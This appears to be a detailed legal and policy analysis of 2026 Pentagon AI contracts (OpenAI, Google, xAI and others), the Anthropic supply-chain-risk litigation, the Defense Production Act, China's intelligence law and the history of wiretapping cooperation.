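OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed a few days earlier to put its Grok models on classified systems, and Google reached a deal in late April. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract. Google's terms leaked, and the other companies' terms remain almost entirely secret.

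All three had worked for the Pentagon since July 2025 under the same kind of contract as Anthropic. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of those contracts and their amendments, obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to help refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", to brief officials on what their models could do, and to forecast the risks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that such close work casts some doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. That inference is somewhat hasty, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck as well as a weapon. But by 2026 all four companies had already chosen to do military work.

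### OpenAI's February text

The contract extract that OpenAI published on 28 February opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", provided that the use fits applicable law, the department's operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The applicable law condition adds nothing, since a lawful purpose already complies with the law. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols might constrain it, but the extract does not name them.

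Nearly all the limits that follow depend on rules that already bind the Pentagon. For example, the model may not take over high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities", meaning law, regulation or department policy. OpenAI's red lines rule out a "social credit" system, but this clause would stop one only if an existing rule required a person to approve the scores.

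When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must follow the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs electronic spying inside the United States. The extract also cites the National Security Act, the main presidential order on intelligence, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, but this excludes very little because almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, even if it is only a budget and a stated purpose. The model may be used for domestic law enforcement where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

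### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so its strength depends on those rules. The main one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The contract cites the 2023 version, which replaced a 2012 directive and covers weapons with autonomous or partly autonomous functions.

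Under the directive, designers must make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive does not require manual control, so the weapon can then operate autonomously. A commander who sent a drone to hunt for tanks in a particular valley for an hour could therefore satisfy the requirement without approving any individual strike.

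The directive also does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no statute prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war either.

This leaves a gap in OpenAI's clause, which bans the model from independently directing weapons where the rules require human *control*. The directive requires human *judgement*, so read literally it may never trigger the ban. A court might well read "control" more loosely, since the drafters cite the directive in the next sentence and presumably had it in mind. Even then, the ban would require only what the directive requires, and a commander's decision to deploy the weapon can be enough to meet that. OpenAI's public red line,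 "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", is much broader.

The sentence that cites the directive is more useful because it requires rigorous verification, validation and testing in realistic environments before the Pentagon deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. This addresses the worry Anthropic had raised about reliability, though it leaves the testing to the Pentagon.

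### Rules "as they exist today"

If a supplier ties its limits to existing rules, the government could loosen those limits by changing the rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that use of its models must meet current standards even if the rules later loosen.

The published wording only partly supports this. The extract cites a dated version of only one rule, Directive 3000.09, and it does so in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy", and the surveillance clause to "applicable DoD directives". Those phrases would normally mean whatever policy is in force when someone uses the model. The years attached to the statutes do little to fix a version, because "FISA Act of 1978" is the name of a law that Congress has amended many times. OpenAI may have a general clause that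 freezes all these rules, but it has not published one.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was concerned that a revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing, or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he also listed protections in the 2023 version, including limits on where a weapon may operate and a way to stop it.

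If the Pentagon cut back the testing required by its directive, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 standard for its own models, because its contract cites the directive by date. If the Pentagon instead weakened the directive's requirement for human judgement, the contract's ban on directing weapons would probably weaken too, because that clause refers to department policy without a date.

### The March additions

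The February text drew a backlash, mostly over surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Michael, and the two sides agreed on additional wording, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI published the additions on 2 March, before anyone had formally signed them. In September a company spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects OpenAI's red lines, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, but did not quote the March wording.

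The first addition bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" leaves room for an agency to collect a great deal about Americans as a by-product. An agency that intercepts a foreign suspect's messages also picks up those of any American who writes to the suspect, which is called incidental collection. The agency can foresee this and still maintain that it did not intend to spy on the American. A qualifier like this is hard to avoid, because without it the Pentagon might breach the contract whenever the model read a foreign intercept involving an American.

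"U.S. persons" is also a narrower term than it may sound. In surveillance law it includes citizens and permanent residents, but not foreign students or workers on temporary visas.

The ban also opens with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the ban is in keeping with those laws or that it prohibits only what they prohibit. On the second reading, the Pentagon could carry out any surveillance that was already legal.

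The second addition makes that reading harder to defend. The department "understands" the ban to cover deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of US persons, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had objected to this practice because it was legal, so a clause forbidding it can have an effect only if it goes beyond existing law.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has raised two doubts about the wording. The first is that "surveillance" might carry its narrower FISA meaning, which excludes the analysis of commercial data. That reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence that mentions commercial data by name. The second, more troublesome doubt is that "tracking" and "monitoring" arguably mean watching someone over time, so a single database query might be neither.

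OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. For now, this keeps the models from some of the agencies most likely to want them for surveillance. But OpenAI paraphrases the assurance and does not include it in the contract language it quotes. OpenAI could also end the exclusion by signing a new agreement.

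Excluding intelligence agencies still leaves room for work with organisations close to them. When OpenAI made this statement, it already had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. The contract does not contradict the statement, because Cyber Command is a combat command and not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command has worked very closely with the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both at the same time.

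### Google's leaked terms

The Information first reported Google's terms in April 2026, relying on an anonymous source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the contract's full details are classified. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, but Google confirmed that the agreement amended an existing contract.

By this account, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. Both sides agree that the models are not meant for, and "should not" serve, mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

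Google's weapons language covers more than OpenAI's in some ways. It expressly includes target selection, and its mention of human control does not depend on whether another rule requires that control. But it uses "should not", which is advisory, whereas a drafter creating an obligation would normally write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's contract does. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

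It is also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the clause does not even advise against mass surveillance of Americans when there is appropriate human oversight and control. A Google spokesperson's statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* has the same ambiguity. The spokesperson defended the deal as responsible because it gives the Pentagon access to Google's commercial models, partly on Google's own infrastructure, with "industry-standard practices and terms".

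Google could also reply that its rivals had agreed to similar language and that refusing carried legal and business risks, as Fortune noted. More than 600 Google employees had urged it not to sign. The risks were real after what had happened to Anthropic, but they are better evidence of why Google accepted the terms than that the limits would work.

### xAI and the May agreements

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks, then added Oracle a few hours later. The first seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. According to DW, the department described the permitted scope as "lawful operational use".

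When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" from Anthropic, thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* called the language highly unusual for a contract. Two months later, it was the standard for classified work.

Very little else about these agreements is public. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress only the permitted scope. She asked Hegseth, among other things, whether all eight companies had the same terms, what safeguards the terms included on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The answer matters because OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer, and Google's leaked terms are clearly different from OpenAI's.

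Warren's letter also asked why the department chose Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. The answer might help show how the Pentagon weighs a supplier's terms against its technology. Press reports she cites suggest that one motive for the deals as a group was to push Anthropic to give up its remaining objections.

| Developer | Permitted scope | Stated limits | Who controls the safeguards | Remedy for breach |
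|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes; military intelligence agencies need a new agreement | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control; no high-stakes decisions where rules require human approval | OpenAI, by its own account | Termination, by its own account |
| Google (leaked terms) | Any lawful government purpose | Advice ("should not") against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, qualified by "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google, which must adjust settings at the government's request | None reported; no veto over lawful decisions |
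| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Lawful operational use | None published | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | None published | Not public | Not public |

### A test case: purchased location data

Suppose an army security office buys six months of phone location records for a city near one of its bases. The records contain no names, but a phone's owner is easy to identify if the phone is at the same address every night. The office asks a model to find people whose movements suggest they are scouting the base for a foreign state, and to work out where they live. Suppose also that Amodei is right that the office legally needs no warrant for any of this.

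As far as outsiders can tell, xAI and the five companies in the last row of the table have agreed to allow the analysis. If they have no unpublished limits, it only has to be lawful.

Google's terms might discourage the office but would probably not stop it. Searching the movements of everyone in a city looks like domestic mass surveillance. But the office could answer that an analyst reviews the results, which is arguably appropriate human oversight, and that the contract only advises against such uses. Google could object but would have no right to veto the work.

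OpenAI's February text would not have limited the office's monitoring much better. The office has a defined purpose and is looking for a particular threat in a particular place, so it could reasonably deny that its monitoring is "unconstrained".

The March additions change the result. The office is deliberately using purchased data to examine where Americans go, which is very close to what the department agreed not to do. The office could argue that one query is not "tracking", but the records cover six months of people's movements. It could also argue that a ban "consistent with applicable laws" permits anything lawful, but that would make the sentence about purchased data pointless, and courts generally avoid reading contracts that way. Its best argument is that it was looking for foreign agents and came across Americans only incidentally. That might succeed if it searched only phones it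 had already linked to foreigners, but not if it searched everybody's.

OpenAI would therefore have the stronger case, assuming the Pentagon signed the March wording. OpenAI's case would be much weaker if the office searched only for foreign students, who are not US persons.

### Do the limits only restate the law?

OpenAI announced that it had won limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those the Pentagon had refused Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics wondered why the Pentagon would accept terms it had just rejected. A likely explanation is that the terms were different. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even if they were lawful, whereas OpenAI's February text mostly required the Pentagon to follow rules that already bound it.

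The critics' reading fits the February text well, though restating the law in a contract still has some value. If the Pentagon broke a surveillance statute, OpenAI would have contractual grounds to leave without waiting for a court or Congress to act. The critics' reading fits the March language on purchased data much less well, because that language forbids something the government may otherwise be free to do.

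Critics also objected that nobody outside could check the rest of the agreement. In March, The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company and the government had withheld "the only proof that matters: the contract itself". The documents released since then add only a little. A contract amendment dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence about those companies' agreements, because the government had not yet produced the documents for their classified deployments.

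OpenAI replies that it backs the contract's wording with cloud-only deployment, control of the safety stack, cleared staff and a refusal to supply models without safety training. It argues that these give the agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract had. Anthropic's written bans were stronger, since its two red lines did not depend on what the law allowed. But Anthropic could neither read nor block the Pentagon's prompts, so OpenAI's technical control, if it works as described, adds protection that Anthropic lacked.

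That control could also bring OpenAI into conflict with its contract. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could object that it had paid for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could reply that it has full discretion over its safety stack. The published extract does not settle which would be right.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted the contract to limit how often OpenAI's models refused requests. Biddle found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract labelled P00003, and a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says the version with the clause was an early draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right,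 the episode counts somewhat in its favour, because the company noticed a term that would have weakened its safeguards and got it removed.

OpenAI's cleared staff may be a weaker check on misuse than they sound. Under the February amendment, its engineers help government employees use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to combatant commands. They might notice misuse, but their main job is to make the deployment succeed. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be involved, but that doesn't settle how much they or the engineers can see.

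For weapons, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping its models off "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those on a drone. It says fully autonomous weapons would require models to run on such devices. This argument is strong for a drone flying where the enemy jams communications, one of the main settings where militaries expect to want such weapons. It is weaker for a fixed base with a reliable connection, like the one in Michael's drone-swarm scenario. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a model that picked targets and assigned weapons to them could be part of an autonomous weapon even if it ran in a distant data centre.

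If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract". It has not published the clause that would allow this, or described any lesser remedy, such as suspending one office's access. Ending the whole agreement would be a drastic response to a single disputed query, so a supplier would have reason to hesitate. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and OpenAI had already seen the Pentagon exclude Anthropic over two restrictions.

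## What can a government lawfully do to a developer that refuses?

A government's mildest option is to stop buying from the developer, and nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Her preliminary injunction of 26 March 2026 blocked the measures against Anthropic while the case went on, but let the Pentagon replace Claude with another company's model.

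The one narrow limit on this freedom is that an agency may not end a contract just to punish a supplier for its political speech, although courts weigh that speech against the agency's interest in running its operations. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin considered the question already settled against the government. But an agency that wants terms the developer won't offer has an ordinary commercial reason to end the contract, so this limit will rarely help a developer that refuses a demand.

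An agency that declines to buy from a developer may still receive its model inside a prime contractor's product, as happened with Claude through Palantir. One established remedy is debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts, usually for fraud or a serious breach. Prime contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. Debarment also gives the company procedural protections. The Pentagon instead used two supply chain statutes and threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

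### Two ways to exclude a supplier

10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary can do this only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on it or degrade it. Congress drafted the original law in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through counterfeit or malicious components.

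The secretary must also consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must then tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Section 3252 does not let the secretary bind other agencies or forbid contractors from dealing with the supplier on unrelated work. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government conceded that no statute supported the order and did not defend it.

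The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It uses broader language and doesn't require an adversary. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, steal data from it, add a malicious function or "otherwise manipulate" it, to spy through it or to "deny" or disrupt its use. An agency head who finds such a risk can bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

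Section 4713 also requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but the agency head can delay both for an urgent national security reason. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review the decision. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the two exclusions in different courts, although Hegseth had ordered both on 3 March.

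Neither statute lets the government rewrite a developer's contract or order it to retrain a model. A developer can keep its terms, though it may lose government work. The threat of exclusion can still pressure it to concede, because the government can also block its sales through prime contractors.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a developer?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of the three laws that could make an unwilling developer supply a model. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to perform them ahead of its other customers' orders, as long as he finds the company capable of doing so. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

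The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders to get ordinary military supplies on time, but using one to remove a supplier's usage restrictions would be unusual. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act allows such an order.

The government would have a fair argument for removing the contract terms. Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were only contractual, so the Pentagon could have ordered the same Claude Gov model it already had, without the two bans, and Anthropic would not have had to build anything.

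Anthropic's best answer probably comes from the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". The two bans had been in Anthropic's Pentagon terms from the start, which makes them look like regular terms. The government could reply that the phrase refers to things like price and delivery, or that Anthropic regularly adjusts its terms for government customers.

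Retraining would be harder to compel. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, which might include a model trained to do work that every existing Claude refuses. The government could cite President Trump's 2020 order under the Act requiring General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators, but that is a weak precedent for a company that objects to the work itself, because General Motors was already preparing to make them. Anthropic might also argue that an order to retrain Claude would compel it to speak, as Apple argued when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone.

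Lin, like Amodei, thought the threat to use the Act was inconsistent with calling Anthropic a security risk. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the Pentagon might distrust a supplier because it badly needs the supplier's model. But an official who really expected sabotage from Anthropic would have little reason to force it to train the next model.

### The two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, though not on its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

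| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September | Why the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No: section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary | Yes: section 4713 covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive | Different statutes |
| Did Hegseth properly rule out milder measures? | No: the record held only boilerplate | Yes: he could prefer "a clean break" | Similar requirement, different scrutiny |
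| Was notice after the decision enough? | No: the government showed no urgency | Yes: the need for speed justified it | Disagreement on the same constitutional question |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes: it retaliated for public criticism | No: it responded to a refused contract term | Disagreement on the same constitutional question |

The courts reached different conclusions on supply chain risk, but the conclusions are compatible because the cases arose under different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252 but held that they did not control a case under the broader law.

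Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the definition in section 3252. Lin answered that Congress was worried about covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many defence suppliers could do the same with an update, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

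CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry association, explains that the D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design to deny some of its functions when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. On this reading, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the court did not need to find that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

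Anthropic objected that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models that are "trapped in amber". This is a good answer, because a military that depends on a model will need its successor. However, the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before approving it. These tests might miss a well-hidden flaw, but they should catch a model that openly refuses military tasks.

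Taken literally, the majority's definition would cover almost every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but kept full discretion over its safety stack, and its classifiers seem to fit the definition as well as Claude's training does. The secretary would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority required little detail on the second point, accepting that Hegseth could avoid the delay and expense of examining every prime contractor's use of Claude.

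### Two readings of the evidence

The courts also described the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit said that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff used the ordinary commercial model. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the company's terms.

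The Maduro raid came up in both rulings. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans applied to an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin instead noted Amodei's undisputed assurance that Anthropic had no objection.

Much of this difference comes from how far each court trusted the government's judgement. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the President and the secretary should balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none.

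She also pointed out that the government kept working with Anthropic after the designation. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. An agency might reasonably use a model to find software flaws while refusing to depend on it in combat, but that would support a narrower restriction than a ban covering every federal agency.

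Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own precedents on notice, including an August 2026 case about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". She took from them the rule that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company respond before applying such a label, unless there is a particular need for urgency. She saw no urgency in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new Claude model.

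The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to act quickly justified giving notice afterwards, and added that any breach of the statute's notice rules was harmless. Anthropic received the supporting materials on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. But Hegseth had declared on social media in February that his decision was final, so his refusal in June is weak evidence that he would have rejected the same arguments before committing himself publicly.

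### Punished for speech, or for refusing a term?

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of limits on AI and that the government's measures harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy caused the measures.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for restrictions on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted against the company only when Anthropic refused "all lawful uses". The majority read Hegseth's post as mainly about the refused term, though it did not endorse his insults about "virtue-signaling" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

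Lin read the same post as a punishment for public criticism. Hegseth had complained that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military. Because the private talks had been polite throughout, Lin concluded that he meant Anthropic's statements to the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's growing hostility in the press as one reason the risk had increased. Lin also found no mention of a supply chain concern in the record from before the dispute became public.

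The courts applied different tests. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Judge Lin in California was also considering a wider set of measures. Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon contract term could explain its exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

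The two rulings are still hard to reconcile on the supply chain decisions, because Hegseth made both decisions on the same day and Michael's memorandum was the main justification for each. Hegseth's private ultimatum of 24 February is good evidence for the majority, because it suggests that refusing the term would have been enough. But the memorandum makes the majority's finding of "no causal connection" look too strong.

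The government's argument in California that Anthropic might secretly alter a model, regardless of what the contract allowed, also complicates the majority's account. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing. The Pentagon could answer that it lost trust in Anthropic because of the refusal. On balance, the refusal was probably enough to cause some kind of exclusion, and Anthropic's public criticism probably helps explain why the government's response was so broad and public.

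If the majority's view prevails, the Constitution protects a developer's criticism of the government's use of AI, but not its refusal of a contract term. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, defends much the same distinction. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued after Lin's ruling that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon remove Claude, including from its contractors' products, but a weaker one for using a supply chain risk law to do so.

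### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question. The case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) describes her as arguing that Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That appears to be a mistake, since the passages that Bot Mutiny and CCIA quote show her arguing the opposite.

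She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, especially "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that it therefore means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

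The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. It also wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". But "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile-sounding acts, and courts often read a general phrase like that as limited to acts of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when the legislative history gives a different account of the threats Congress had in mind.

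Henderson's reading also fits the statute's purpose better. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product. A law written to catch hidden threats would then apply most clearly to the suppliers that are most open about their terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

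### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

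The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but this case is a stronger candidate than most because the decision was split and the majority's definition was broad. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

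In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April without seeking an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, wrote in mid-October that both rulings could face years of appeals, but it did not report an appeal against the August order.

For now, Lin's order protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation and from most agencies' attempts to carry out the President's ban, so civilian agencies can buy Claude. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, and the Volokh Conspiracy reported in April that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it. A company that makes boots for the army can use Claude to answer customer emails, but not in its work for the Pentagon.

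### China's duty to assist

An American developer that faces exclusion can still refuse and accept the loss of business. In China, however, Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. Obstructing their lawful work can lead to up to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution if it amounts to a crime.

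An intelligence agency could plausibly use these articles to ask a Chinese developer for users' conversations, a model without usage restrictions, or engineers to retrain a model. The law does not mention any of these or specify how much help is "necessary". It also requires the agencies to act lawfully and to protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has relied on such limits to argue that Chinese law cannot force it to put back doors in its equipment.

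Those limits are hard to enforce. The law does not require an independent judge to approve a request, and China's administrative courts do not hear challenges to "acts of state" in areas such as defence. A company that thought a request went too far might have nowhere to challenge it.

Outsiders know little about how China's intelligence agencies use the law, because companies must keep their cooperation secret. The lack of well-known refusals could mean that companies always comply, or that agencies seldom demand anything a company would want to resist. Officials may not need to cite the law, since companies depend on the state for licences and many have Communist Party committees. A Chinese developer's published usage policy is therefore poor evidence of what it would refuse to do for an intelligence agency.

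The difference from the United States would be smaller if a president used the Defense Production Act against a developer, because the developer would have a legal duty to supply its model. But the company could still challenge the order in open court, as Anthropic challenged its exclusion.

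## What does the history of wiretapping and encryption show?

Lawful access, the state's legally authorised access to communications or data that a private company holds, has been in dispute since the days of the telegram. When governments asked for help, some communications companies gave it informally, some were legally required to build access into their networks, and a few refused.

These cases differ from most AI disputes because a wiretap takes information from a company's customers, usually without their knowledge. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon was itself the customer. An order for a suspected spy's chatbot conversations would be much more like a wiretap.

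### Help without a court order

In August 1945, as wartime censorship ended, US Army intelligence asked three telegraph companies for copies of international telegrams. Company lawyers warned that interception in peacetime would be illegal. The companies agreed anyway, provided the attorney general personally assured them of protection from lawsuits. The National Security Agency (NSA) later took over the arrangement, Project SHAMROCK, which ran until May 1975, according to *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report from the Church Committee's Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses. In the project's last two years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

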